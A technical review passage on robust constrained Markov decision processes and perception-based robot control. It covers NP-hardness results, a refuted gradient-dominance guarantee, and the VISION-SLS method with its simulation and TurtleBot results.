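Dynamic programming fails once there are budgets, because the best action in a state then depends on what the policy does elsewhere. Suppose squeezing past a chair carries a 0.5% risk of collision. That is acceptable under a 1% budget if the rest of the route is safe, but not if the rest uses 0.8%. Combining the costs into one doesn't help either. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) points out that the objective and the constraint may have different worst-case environments.

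Linear programming solves constrained MDPs in a single known environment because each total cost is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. With several environments, the same policy produces different frequencies in each, and the problem is no longer convex.

The third method replaces the constraint with a penalty. It optimises the Lagrangian, the objective plus $\lambda$ times the constraint violation, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ until the constraint holds. In a known environment, a suitable weight recovers the value of the original problem, a property called strong duality. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that strong duality can fail in robust problems, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

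Their example has two states, which can stand for a robot that is either working or charging. While working, the robot may try to dock. The attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 25% and 75%, and after one step of charging the robot returns to work. Let $V_0$ be the discounted worst-case time spent working and $V_1$ the discounted worst-case time spent charging, with $\gamma = 0.5$. If the docking probability were known, the two times would always add up to 2, so the trade-off between them would be a straight line. With the uncertainty, the worst case for work is that docking succeeds often, and the worst case for charging is that it rarely does. The trade-off becomes a curve:

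$$V_0 = \frac{3}{1+V_1} - 1$$

Suppose the robot needs $V_1 \ge 1/9$. (Ma and colleagues set the threshold at 1, which no policy can reach here because the maximum is 2/9.) The best policy tries to dock 47% of the time and achieves $V_0 = 1.7$. But the curve lies below the straight line between its ends, so $V_0 + \lambda V_1$ is largest at one end for any weight $\lambda$. The penalty method therefore selects a robot that never tries to dock, or one that always does, instead of the best policy in between. The best value it can calculate is 1.73, which no single policy achieves while meeting the constraint.

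Even with the right weight, training can get stuck. Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, each in the direction that reduces its cost fastest. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* gives an example where the gradient of the objective comes from one environment and the gradient of the constraint from another, and the two cancel at a poor policy. If the example is modified slightly, this policy becomes a strict local minimum, so any small change to the policy makes the Lagrangian worse. The paper proves that the loss can be at least $3\gamma/16$ of the largest possible total cost, or about 17% for $\gamma = 0.9$. The later correction to the paper does not affect this result.

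### The epigraph method

To avoid adding gradients, the same paper rewrote the problem. Let $f(\pi)$ be the worst-case objective and $h(\pi)$ the largest amount by which the policy exceeds a budget in the worst case. The epigraph form looks for the smallest target $y$ that some policy can meet:

$$\min_y\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{f(\pi) - y,\; h(\pi)\} \le 0$$

The algorithm has two loops. The outer loop tries a target, such as a delivery cost of 50 in a range from 0 to 100. If the inner loop finds a policy that meets the target and all the budgets, the next target is 25, and otherwise it is 75. Each try halves the remaining range. The inner loop improves the policy by gradient steps. Each step uses only the gradient of the requirement the policy currently violates most, so gradients are not summed and cannot cancel.

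The paper claimed that this method would find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, exceeding no budget by more than $\varepsilon$, after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ worst-case policy evaluations. Halving $\varepsilon$ would therefore require about 16 times as many evaluations. The paper presented this as the first such guarantee for RCMDPs. In tests on random problems with five constraints, the method quickly found low-cost policies that met the constraints, while penalty methods failed in some settings.

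### The withdrawn guarantee

The guarantee depended on the paper's Theorem 4, under which any stationary point reached by the inner loop would be the best policy overall. A stationary point is a policy for which the gradient gives no direction of improvement. The underlying property, called subgradient dominance, holds in a single known environment if training has a nonzero chance of starting in each state.

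The difficulty arises when two environments are equally bad for the current policy. The gradient method then stops if some weighted average of the two gradients offers no improvement. To apply the result for a single environment, the proof needed one of the individual gradients to offer no improvement. It bridged the gap with this identity:

$$\min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} xy \;=\; \min_{y \in \operatorname{conv}(\mathcal{Y})} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} xy$$

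Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of gradients, $\operatorname{conv}(\mathcal{Y})$ is the set of all their weighted averages, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible changes to the policy. An erratum at the head of the paper shows that the identity is false. Take $\mathcal{Y} = \{-1, 1\}$ and $\mathcal{X} = [-1, 1]$. For either value of $y$, the best $x$ equals $y$ and the product $xy$ is 1, so the left side is 1. But $\operatorname{conv}(\mathcal{Y})$ includes 0, and when $y = 0$ the product is 0 for every $x$, so the right side is 0. For the robot, this means that each environment on its own would allow an improvement, but in opposite directions, and the average of their gradients allows none.

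The erratum states that the main result, Corollary 1, is also incorrect. The epigraph form removed the conflict between the objective and the constraints, but a conflict between environments remained. The outer loop is still valid, because its search over targets works with any inner method that reliably finds the best policy for a given target. But it lacks an efficient inner method that does this in general.

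Wang, Ho and Petrik had claimed the same property for robust MDPs in 2023. In the epigraph paper, Toshinori Kitamura and coauthors noticed that the 2023 proof bounded a positive number by a negative one, and they offered their own proof as the correction. Kitamura, the first author, later led the 2026 paper that showed that the property itself does not hold.

### A trap with two environments

The counterexample of Kitamura and colleagues has only three states: two places and a collision. One place is hazardous, and it is a different one in each of the two environments. The first action takes the robot to the hazardous place, or keeps it there, without harm. The second action is harmless at the other place but causes a collision at the hazardous one. After a collision, the robot continues from the other place.

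Always choosing the first action is best, since the robot then never causes a collision. Always choosing the second causes at most one. Mixing the two is worse, because the first action keeps bringing the robot to the hazardous place and the second then makes it collide. Working through the example with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives these costs:

| Probability of the first action, at both places | Worst-case cost |
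|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.577 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A gradient method that starts at the policy in the top row of the table would have to pass through much worse policies to reach the one in the bottom row. Kitamura and colleagues prove that it never gets there if its steps are small enough, because every action probability stays within three step sizes of its starting value. The optimal cost of 0.1, in the bottom row, comes entirely from the 10% of runs that start in the collision state. The policy where the method gets stuck has five times that cost.

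### How hard the problem is

Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with only two environments, so the difficulty is not limited to gradient methods. The simplest version considers policies that don't randomise. At each stage, the robot chooses which environment's cost a given weight is added to. The worst case is the larger of the two totals, so the best policy divides the weights as evenly as possible. With weights of 3, 5 and 8, it can achieve totals of 8 and 8. Deciding whether a list of weights can be divided evenly is a well-known NP-hard problem. Tossing a coin at every stage would equalise the expected totals without solving that problem, so Li gives a second construction in which randomising adds extra cost.

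Near-optimal policies can be hard to find too. Kitamura and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a robust MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each clause becomes an environment, where the robot begins by moving to the state for that clause. It then picks one of the clause's three variables, moves to that variable's state and picks true or false. Unless its choice satisfies the clause, it receives a penalty of 1 at every later step.

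A memoryless policy behaves the same way whenever it reaches a variable's state, so it has to give each variable the same value for all clauses. If the puzzle has a solution, some policy has a worst-case cost of zero; otherwise, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, which is 3.6 out of a possible 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. An efficient algorithm that always came closer to the optimum than this bound could solve every such puzzle.

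The second hardness result concerns RCMDPs directly. The proof uses rectangular uncertainty and turns each clause into a constraint, which shows that even deciding whether any policy meets all the budgets is NP-hard. For $\gamma = 0.9$, each budget in the construction is about 8.2. If the puzzle has no solution, every policy exceeds at least one budget by 0.37 or more, so the difficulty does not come from rounding.

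| Result | Environments | Costs | What is NP-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | two | one | finding the exact optimum |
| Kitamura and colleagues, first result | one per clause | one | finding a near-optimal policy |
| Kitamura and colleagues, second result | rectangular set | one constraint per clause | finding a near-optimal policy, or deciding whether any policy meets the budgets |

These results leave open how hard it is to find a near-optimal policy with two environments, or to satisfy two or three constraints under rectangular uncertainty. The question about constraints matters in practice because a household robot might have only a few budgets.

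### When gradient methods still work

Kitamura and colleagues also prove that gradient methods find near-optimal policies under either of two conditions, again provided training can start in every state. The first condition is that every policy has exactly one worst-case environment, though costs may still be uncertain. The second is that, among the environments tied for worst, one has the highest expected cost for every action in every state. An action that improves the policy in that environment then improves it in all the others.

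Gradient methods can handle rectangular uncertainty without constraints, because a rectangular robust MDP with a single cost meets the second condition. They can also handle constraints in a single known environment, because such a constrained MDP meets the first. Combining constraints with rectangular uncertainty recreates the hard cases.

The first condition is more restrictive than it looks. Li shows that if $\mathcal{P}$ is a finite list of environments and every policy has a unique worst case, all policies must share the same worst-case environment. Otherwise, gradually changing one policy into another would at some point produce a tie for the worst case. The designer could therefore keep only that shared environment, leaving a non-robust problem.

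For infinite sets, the designer can make the worst-case environment unique by subtracting a penalty from the cost of environments far from a nominal one. The penalised worst-case cost can be lower than the true one by as much as the largest penalty, so the designer must reduce the budget by that amount to guarantee that the constraint holds for every environment in $\mathcal{P}$. If the set isn't rectangular, the penalty must also be strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the cost, which can require a large reduction in the budget.

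### What other algorithms still guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues name four papers that relied on the refuted property or treated it as true. Three other recent RCMDP algorithms are not on that list, but this doesn't show that their proofs are correct. The hardness results still limit what any of these algorithms can guarantee.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, improves whichever constraint the policy violates, and improves the objective when it violates none. It also tracks the best objective so far. After $T$ updates, both the loss and the constraint violation are at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term of order $c$, where $c$ is the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two environments. More training doesn't remove the second term. In the puzzle with rectangular uncertainty, two environments can send the robot to entirely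 different states, so $c$ has its maximum value of 1 and the bound doesn't contradict NP-hardness.

The second term can be large even when $c$ is small. Suppose one environment is harmless and another has a 1% chance per step of a failure that costs 1 at every later step. Then $c$ is 0.01, but for $\gamma = 0.99$ the total cost is 0 in the first environment and about 50 out of 100 in the second. In the experiments, the algorithm learned a longer but safer route around obstacles in a grid of 24 cells, while a non-robust method learned the shortest route, which is risky on a slippery floor. In a task where a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, the algorithm also had much lower constraint costs than the non-robust method when gravity was stronger than expected.

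Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm also switches between the constraints and the objective, but it doesn't search over targets. They claim it finds a policy that meets the constraints and is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ iterations. Arnob Ghosh co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 hardness paper. Their results are compatible if the algorithm's assumptions exclude the hard cases, or if the constants in its bound grow very quickly with problem size. Unless P = NP, the algorithm can't efficiently reach this accuracy on every rectangular RCMDP when the number of constraints is unrestricted.

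*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the Lagrangian and trains the policy against an adversary that adjusts the environment. It reports an error of order $1/T$ with exact gradients, and about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples for an average regret of $\varepsilon$ without them. As the docking example shows, a method that optimises the Lagrangian perfectly can still miss the best permitted policy. Average regret over training also doesn't bound the cost of the policy the robot ends up using.

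### What hardness implies for a robot

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves every robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP). The RCMDP for a particular robot may still be tractable. Engineers routinely solve instances of many useful planning problems that are NP-hard in general, because real instances have structure that the worst cases lack.

More importantly, the results concern *finding* a policy. Calculating the worst-case costs of a given policy is easy if $\mathcal{P}$ is a finite list or a suitable rectangular set. A designer can therefore run a method that has no guarantee, such as the epigraph algorithm, and then calculate the worst-case costs of the policy it produces. If these are within the budgets, the policy satisfies the constraints in every environment in $\mathcal{P}$, however the algorithm found it. However, the policy may be far from optimal, and if the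 search fails, a suitable policy may still exist.

Zero budgets are also easier to handle than positive ones when the uncertainty is rectangular. The algorithm first removes every action that itself incurs a constraint cost. It then repeatedly removes every action that could lead, in any permitted environment, to a state with no actions left, until nothing changes. This takes at most as many rounds as there are states. If a starting state has no actions left, no safe policy exists. Otherwise, dynamic programming finds the best policy among the remaining actions. Limits that must hold at every moment, which matter most for a robot, therefore avoid the hardness that comes from dividing up a positive budget. However, a zero budget forbids any action that has any chance of causing a collision, so the transitions in $\mathcal{P}$ have to rule out some events completely.

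If the real uncertainty isn't rectangular, deciding whether any policy meets a budget of zero can be hard, because the first puzzle construction has a zero-cost policy exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The designer can still enlarge the set until it is rectangular, which keeps the procedure above efficient and safe, but the procedure may then report that no safe policy exists when one does. Li describes a similar option, in which an adversary may choose a new environment at every step based on what has happened so far. Dynamic programming then works for a single cost without rectangularity. The adversary can also keep the same environment throughout, so a policy's worst-case cost against it is at least as high as in any fixed environment in $\mathcal{P}$.

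Memory would also remove the difficulty in both puzzle constructions, because a policy that remembered which clause it had come from could choose the value that satisfies that clause. Li restricts attention to memoryless policies because a history-dependent policy can need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the run. But a robot carrying a mug needs to remember very little to estimate the mug's weight.

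Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) follow this idea in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They compute a small set of policies in advance and let the robot choose among them as it gathers evidence. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and its success rate falls with the square of the calibration error. The best single calibration can fall short of the ideal one by up to 1/4. The largest shortfall drops to 1/16 with three calibrations to choose from and 1/64 with five. Choosing the best set is hard in general, even for a single policy with rectangular uncertainty, but they give a practical method that divides the uncertainty into cells and groups similar policies. These figures apply once the robot has identified the best policy in the set, so they don't cover constraint violations while it is still finding out. The method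 also minimises lost performance rather than enforcing constraints.

### From finite tables to continuous states

All of this theory assumes a finite table of states, and a grid over the many state variables of a real robot would be far too large. Even when gradient methods work, Kitamura and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows as the square of the number of states times the inverse fourth power of the smallest starting probability. If training starts in every state equally often, the bound grows as the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by 64. The bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Real training may need far fewer updates, but the bound then doesn't help in deciding when to stop.

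In a continuous state space, the probability of starting in any exact state is usually zero, which makes the bound infinite. Extending the bound to such spaces would require assuming that the training runs cover every region that a good policy visits in any permitted environment. For a home robot, those regions include the states just before a collision, where training runs can feasibly start only in simulation.

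Another obstacle is that the theorems assume an algorithm can adjust the action probabilities in each state separately. A neural network policy shares its parameters among all states, so a change that improves the robot's behaviour near a table may worsen it near a person. The network can also introduce local minima. Extending the theorems to such policies would require showing that the network can represent the necessary improvements and that training finds them.

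A guarantee for a robot would also need a way to calculate worst-case costs over a continuum of states, with an error bound that holds for every policy the algorithm might try. A small average error would not be enough, because training tends to favour policies whose costs are underestimated. The most promising structure in these papers is a generalisation of rectangularity in which every transition is a mixture of a few basic patterns and only the patterns are uncertain. Gradient methods keep their guarantee for a single cost under this structure, and the number of patterns need not grow with the number of states. Someone would still have to show that a few patterns can describe a gripper touching a mug, and multiple constraints would remain hard.

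Finally, an RCMDP policy reads the state directly from the table, which a robot with only camera images cannot do.

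## Control from camera images with bounded perception error

A robot that has only a camera must infer its state from images, and the inference is never exact. Robust control can treat this error as another disturbance. A neural network compresses each image to a few numbers that depend on the state in a simple way. The engineer bounds the error in those numbers, and the planner widens the tube to allow for it, so the proof can use the bound without having to deal with pixels.

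The one-dimensional system from the section on tubes shows what this costs. Its controller read the deviation $e_k$ exactly and removed half of it at every step. Suppose it now reads $e_k + n_k$, with a perception error $n_k$ of at most $\nu$ in either direction. It then removes half of a slightly wrong number:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - 0.5\,(e_k + n_k) + w_k = 0.5\,e_k + (w_k - 0.5\,n_k)$$

The perception error adds up to $0.5\nu$ to the disturbance of 0.1. With the nonlinear remainder of up to $0.2e^2$, a tube of radius $r$ now requires

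$$0.5\,r + 0.1 + 0.5\,\nu + 0.2\,r^2 \;\le\; r .$$

| Largest perception error $\nu$ | Tube radius, linear | Tube radius, with remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | no tube exists |

At $\nu = 0.4$ the tube fills the whole permitted range from −1 to 1, so this method can't guarantee that the robot stays within its limits if the error is any larger. The linear system could tolerate an error of 0.8, so the nonlinearity halves the tolerable perception error in this example.

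Unlike a bump in the floor, perception error depends on the robot's route. Suppose the robot can carry the tea through a dim corridor, where $\nu$ is 0.5, or past a window, where it is 0.1. No tube exists for the corridor, while the tube by the window has a radius of 0.35. A planner that picks the shortest route before computing the tube will choose the corridor and have no guarantee, whereas one that optimises route and tube together will go past the window. Control engineers call such detours information gathering. Conventional designs often miss them because they rely on the separation principle, which lets engineers design the state estimator and the controller independently.

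### Earlier work on learned perception

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2020) used bounds on perception error to guarantee control of a known linear system, motivated by autonomous vehicles. Their learned perception map predicts a linear function of the state, such as the vehicle's position, from each image. They assume that the map and the process that generates the images are both smooth, so a small movement changes the error only slightly. Measuring the error at closely spaced points therefore also bounds it between them. For example, if the position error changes by at most 0.5 cm per centimetre moved and every point lies within 10 cm of a sample, the error at any point is at most 5 cm larger than at the nearest sample.

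This is a valid proof if the smoothness constant is right, but the number of samples grows quickly with the number of variables. Covering a 4 by 4 metre room at intervals of 10 cm and 0.1 radians takes about 100,000 images. Adding a chair that can be anywhere and face any direction raises this to about ten billion. Smoothness can also fail, for example when a vehicle passes behind a pillar and disappears from an overhead camera's view within a few centimetres of travel.

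Dean and Recht continued this work in 2021 with *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*. In 2022, Chou, Ozay and Berenson combined learned perception modules with contraction theory to plan safe motions from images.

The permitted perception error can also be calculated from the requirement, and is 0.4 in the one-dimensional example. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses data and models of the controller and the machine to derive a specification for a neural state estimator. If the estimator meets it, the closed loop is stable. The paper also uses these specifications to find the conditions in which a visual controller works, taking an automated landing system as its example. The method requires describing the environment with a finite set of parameters, which is easier for a runway than for a living room.

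### How VISION-SLS turns an image into a bounded measurement

Leeman and colleagues presented VISION-SLS at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. It extends the approach to nonlinear dynamics and uses DINOv2, a vision foundation model that learned general visual features from unlabeled images. DINOv2 stays fixed throughout. It turns an image $y$ into a long list of features $\psi(y)$, which a small neural network $p$ reduces to three numbers for a car and five for a quadrotor.

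These numbers should match $Cx$, a linear function of the state. Training adjusts the network $p$ and the matrix $C$ together to minimise

$$\lVert p(\psi(y)) - Cx \rVert \;-\; \lambda\,\sigma_{\min}(\mathcal{O}) .$$

The first term measures the mismatch. It isn't enough on its own, because training could reduce it to zero by setting both $p$ and $C$ to zero. The second term rewards observability, the ability to recover the state from a sequence of observations. $\mathcal{O}$ lists the values of $Cx$ that the dynamics predict over several future steps. $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much this list changes when the state changes in the direction that is hardest to detect. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero, some change in the state leaves the list unchanged.

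The car's state consists of two position coordinates, the heading and the speed. The entries for speed in the learned matrix $C$ are all zero, so the controller has to infer the speed from successive images. The observability term also makes the network less likely to encode visible details irrelevant to control. Leeman and colleagues argue that the more common method, training a network to reconstruct the image from a short code, often preserves such details and loosens the error bound.

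Next comes the error bound. For each recorded pair of a state $x_i$ and an image $y_i$, they compute the residual

$$r_i = \lVert p(\psi(y_i)) - Cx_i \rVert_\infty ,$$

the largest mismatch in any of the numbers. They then fit a polynomial $b(x)$ that should lie above the residuals while staying as low as possible. The bound depends on the state, so it can be tight where the camera has a clear view and loose behind an obstruction. The fitting procedure lets individual residuals lie above the polynomial at a penalty, which prevents a few odd images from inflating the bound everywhere. As a result, the bound doesn't have to cover even the data to which they fitted it.

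Both steps need images paired with known states. A simulator can generate these pairs easily, and Leeman and colleagues used 300,000 for the car and two million for the quadrotor. They used 1,096 pairs for a real robot, where someone has to measure the true state for each image by other means.

### The controller and its solver

The planner uses system level synthesis (SLS), as for robots that measure their full state, but each set of response matrices now has a counterpart for perception errors:

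$$x_k - z_k = \sum_j \left(\Phi^{xw}_{k,j}\,w_j + \Phi^{xe}_{k,j}\,e_j\right), \qquad u_k - v_k = \sum_j \left(\Phi^{uw}_{k,j}\,w_j + \Phi^{ue}_{k,j}\,e_j\right)$$

Here $z_k$ and $v_k$ are again the planned state and input, $w_j$ is a disturbance, and $e_j$ is now a perception error. In the one-dimensional example without the remainder, the responses to disturbances sum to 2 and those to perception errors sum to 1, which gives the radius $2 \times 0.1 + \nu$ in the table above.

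The matrices must be consistent with the dynamics, as before, and also with the sensor, because the controller can react to a disturbance only through its effect on the observations. Both conditions are linear in the unknown matrices, so finding the best feedback around a fixed plan remains a convex problem.

The resulting controller is simple. It applies the planned input plus a weighted sum of the differences between the numbers it has received from the camera so far and the numbers it expected:

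$$u_k = v_k + \sum_j K_{k,j}\,\bigl(p(\psi(y_{j+1})) - C z_j\bigr)$$

While the robot moves, the computer only has to process each image and do a few multiplications. The paper's formula also has a term for the difference between the true and planned starting states. A robot with only a camera can't evaluate that term, so something else would have to measure its starting state.

The solver again alternates between linearising the dynamics and adjusting the plan. In each round it computes the control responses with a Riccati recursion, which runs backwards from the end of the plan, and the estimation responses with a Kalman filter. It then combines the two and updates the tube. It stops when the plan hardly changes or after 20 rounds. Leeman and colleagues prove that this combination is optimal if there are no constraints and the objective is quadratic. With constraints it is a heuristic and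 may miss the best controller, but this doesn't affect safety if the final plan and its tube satisfy the conditions of the next theorem.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The central result, Proposition 3, turns each safety limit into a stricter limit on the plan. Suppose the $i$-th limit has the form $c_i^\top(x_k, u_k) + b_i \le 0$. The plan must satisfy

$$c_i^\top (z_k, v_k) + b_i + \sum_{j \le k} \left( \lVert c_i^\top \Phi^{w}_{k,j}\,\Sigma_j \rVert_1 + \lVert c_i^\top \Phi^{e}_{k,j}\,\Upsilon_j \rVert_1 \right) \le 0 .$$

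The matrix $\Phi^w$ combines the state and input responses to disturbances, and $\Phi^e$ does the same for perception errors. $\Sigma_j$ gives the size of the physical errors at step $j$, and $\Upsilon_j$ gives the size of the perception errors. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, which equals the largest effect that errors between −1 and 1 can have.

The error sizes depend on the width of the tube, since a wider tube allows more linearisation error and includes places with a worse view. The deviations computed from these errors must therefore also stay within the tube width $\tau_k$ used to calculate the errors. This condition corresponds to the inequality for $r$ in one dimension.

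If the plan meets both conditions, the real robot satisfies its limits at every step of the plan, under these assumptions:

- The robot starts within a stated range around the planned starting state, and every disturbance and sensor error stays within its bound.
- The planner has the correct dynamics $f$, apart from the bounded disturbance, and $f$ is twice continuously differentiable.
- A known function bounds everything that the linearised dynamics leave out, for every deviation inside the tube. This function must also cover the disturbance.
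- The perception bound holds at every state inside the tube.

The theorem covers constraints that are linear in the state and the input. Avoiding an obstacle is not a linear constraint, so the solver replaces the obstacle's edge with a straight line near the planned position and updates the line in each round. This is safe for a circular obstacle because the line touches the circle and the robot stays on the opposite side of the line from the circle.

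Proposition 3's guarantee lasts only until the plan ends. The proposition doesn't show that a safe plan will still exist at later steps, whereas the 2025 theorem of Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger does for robots that measure their full state. A terminal set in which the robot can rest would help, but even at rest the robot would have to recognise from its images that it is in that set.

### Results in simulation and on a TurtleBot

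Leeman and colleagues ran each simulated system 750 times, using 50 random disturbance sequences from each of 15 random starting states. They compared VISION-SLS with two simpler planners. The certainty-equivalent planner chooses its route as if observations were perfect and computes the tube only afterwards. The non-robust planner chooses a route with good views but leaves no margin for errors.

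| System | State variables | Observation | Runs with a violation: VISION-SLS | Certainty-equivalent | Non-robust | Time to compute the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 2 | position, with varying error | 0% | 9.87% | 12.27% | 1.2 s |
| Car | 4 | overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% | 3.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 10 | onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 5.6 s |
| Humanoid | 59 | joint angles and body pose | 0% | 0% | 98% | 3.2 hours |
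| TurtleBot (real) | 5 | onboard camera | none in 3 runs | not reported | not reported | 5.8 s |

The point robot task is a standard test of information gathering. The robot has to reach a point two metres away. Its position error is up to 8 cm along the straight path, but zero along a line two metres to the side. VISION-SLS made a detour towards the error-free line, which reduced the tube cost, a weighted measure of the tube's size, to 660, from 832 for the certainty-equivalent plan.

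The car had to cross a parking lot in 4.5 seconds without hitting other cars, and an almost opaque patch hid the middle of the lot from the overhead camera. The fitted error bound was about ten times as large in the darkest region as in the clearest. The certainty-equivalent planner's route crossed the hidden area, while VISION-SLS planned a route around it, which reduced the tube cost from 3,410 to 2,710. With VISION-SLS, the car reached its goal without a collision in 98.53% of runs, compared with 93.47% for the certainty-equivalent planner and 48.13% for the non-robust one. Leeman and colleagues also adapted a 2023 method by Tong, Dawson and Fan, which estimates the distance to obstacles from the image and uses it in a safety filter. The adapted method succeeded in 65.47% of runs and violated a constraint in 27.93%.

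For the quadrotor, which flew between obstacles in a cluttered room, the detour barely changed the tube cost, which was 3,120 instead of 3,130. The paper is inconsistent about how the certainty-equivalent planner performed in this test. According to one sentence, it collides with obstacles, but according to the results table and a later sentence, it succeeds in every run. The nearly equal tube costs fit the second account better.

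Another comparison used a small racing car with a laser scanner that measures 64 distances. VISION-SLS was safe in all runs, while Yang, Pappas and colleagues reported in 2023 that their own method was safe in 93% of runs on this task. Because 64 distances are already a fairly small observation, this test provides little evidence about control from images.

The humanoid was the largest system by far, but it had no camera. Leeman and colleagues left vision out to test how the method copes with many state variables. The controller received 30 measurements (23 joint angles plus the body's position and orientation) and had to infer the speeds. The robot had to follow a backflip for 0.6 seconds, and the model covered only the airborne phase, which avoided contact, the hardest part of the dynamics. Since the measurement error was the same everywhere, the robot could not get more accurate measurements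 by moving differently, and the certainty-equivalent planner found the same solution.

In the real-world test, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot 4 drove about three metres past furniture in an office. It stayed inside its tubes in all three runs, but that is too few to reliably estimate how often it would fail. Leeman and colleagues used a constant error bound of 0.05 for this robot instead of a state-dependent one, so it could not reduce the bound by moving to a better view either.

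### The error bound and the twelve violations

The car succeeded in 739 of its 750 runs and violated a constraint in 12. These add up to 751, so at least one run counted as a success despite a violation. In that run, the car presumably broke another constraint, such as its limit on speed, without hitting anything.

An abstract on the conference website, under the earlier title *Seeing is Believing*, still reports zero observed violations. The final title describes the control as "safe" instead of "certified".

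One possible cause of the violations is that the software does not fully implement the theorem. In an appendix, Leeman and colleagues state that they left out the linearisation error for simplicity, because the tubes achieved 100% constraint satisfaction in practice. The car did not achieve this, but the omission is unlikely to explain most of its violations. At 2 m/s, with the speed off by 0.04 m/s and the heading by 0.04 radians, linearisation misplaces the car by at most about half a millimetre per step, and the planner allowed for a disturbance of 10 mm per step. The solver may also have stopped too early, since it used all 20 of its permitted rounds on the car.

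The perception bound is a more likely culprit. Leeman and colleagues tested it at 500 random states in the parking lot, after fitting it to different amounts of data:

| Image–state pairs used to fit the bound | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test states where the bound held | 91.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 99% | 99% |

Fifty pairs already give a usable bound, so adapting the method to another place would be quick. But Proposition 3 requires the bound to hold for every image. If the errors were independent, a bound that holds for 99% of images would fail at least once in about a quarter of 30-image runs. Most of these failures do no harm, because the tube also leaves room for a worst-case combination of disturbances that rarely occurs.

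More data didn't raise the coverage above 99%, perhaps because a third-degree polynomial can't follow the sharp edge of the hidden area, or because the fitting procedure tolerates outliers. Leeman and colleagues mention that bounds based on smoothness, as in the work of Dean and colleagues, or on formal verification of the neural network would be rigorous, but such bounds are typically too cautious or hard to use in an optimiser.

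### How much of the question this answers

VISION-SLS combines robustness, constraints, nonlinear dynamics and camera images in one theorem, which Kojima and colleagues didn't foresee in their survey. But no single test combined all the difficulties. The systems with cameras had at most ten state variables and were only mildly nonlinear. In the quadrotor model, for example, the only nonlinear terms are the tangents of two tilt angles. The humanoid was strongly nonlinear, but it was tested without a camera.

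The method also assumes that the robot's state determines the image, apart from a bounded error. If someone moves the sofa, the robot can be in the same place and receive a very different image. A planner for the robot carrying tea would have to include the sofa and the person in the state, with known dynamics for both, or accept an error bound that covers every arrangement of the room. Leeman and colleagues say that the bound is most reliable near the conditions in which they collected the data. They wrote in the first version of the paper that a "new" environment requires only a new bound, but changed "new" to "similar" in the final version.

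Computation time is another limitation. In these tests the computer planned the whole movement before the robot set off, and planning the car's movement took nearly as long as carrying it out. The plan would not account for a person who stepped into the room partway through. Leeman and colleagues suggest running the calculation on a graphics processor, as Fang and Chou did for robots that measure their full state.

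The foundation model, DINOv2, only supplies visual features. The robot's movements come from a conventional planner with a known model of the robot and a goal given as coordinates. A better vision model would make the error bound smaller and the tube narrower without changing the proof. The approach is attractive for perception because it doesn't require analysing the inside of a large network, but it doesn't apply to a vision-language-action model, which outputs the movements directly.

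Leeman and colleagues leave total occlusion, learned dynamics and an optimal solver for the constrained problem to future work. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Epistemically Aware Predictive Visuomotor Control*, they had already noted that the method can become overly cautious when there are entire regions the camera can't observe.

### Learning the dynamics as well

In *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), Glen Chou's group at Georgia Tech trains a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed version of the camera image will change when the robot acts. The planner uses SLS to build tubes in the space of compressed images, called the latent space, without access to the robot's dynamics or physical state.

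Without a known model, nobody can state a worst-case bound on the prediction error. Nath and colleagues instead use conformal prediction to set a bound that a chosen share of new errors will fall below. If a 20-step plan is allowed a 5% probability of failure, each step is allowed 0.25%. They prove that the system stays inside its tubes for the entire plan with at least the chosen probability, provided that the errors during operation are statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration data. This condition is hard to meet because the controller influences which situations arise. The theorem also describes deviations with a linearised model and includes no term for the linearisation error.

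A robot can be physically unsafe even when its latent state is inside a tube. A separate classifier, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, must determine which latent states are permitted. Nath and colleagues took the labels from a simulator with access to the true constraint and calibrated the classifier to reject most unsafe images.

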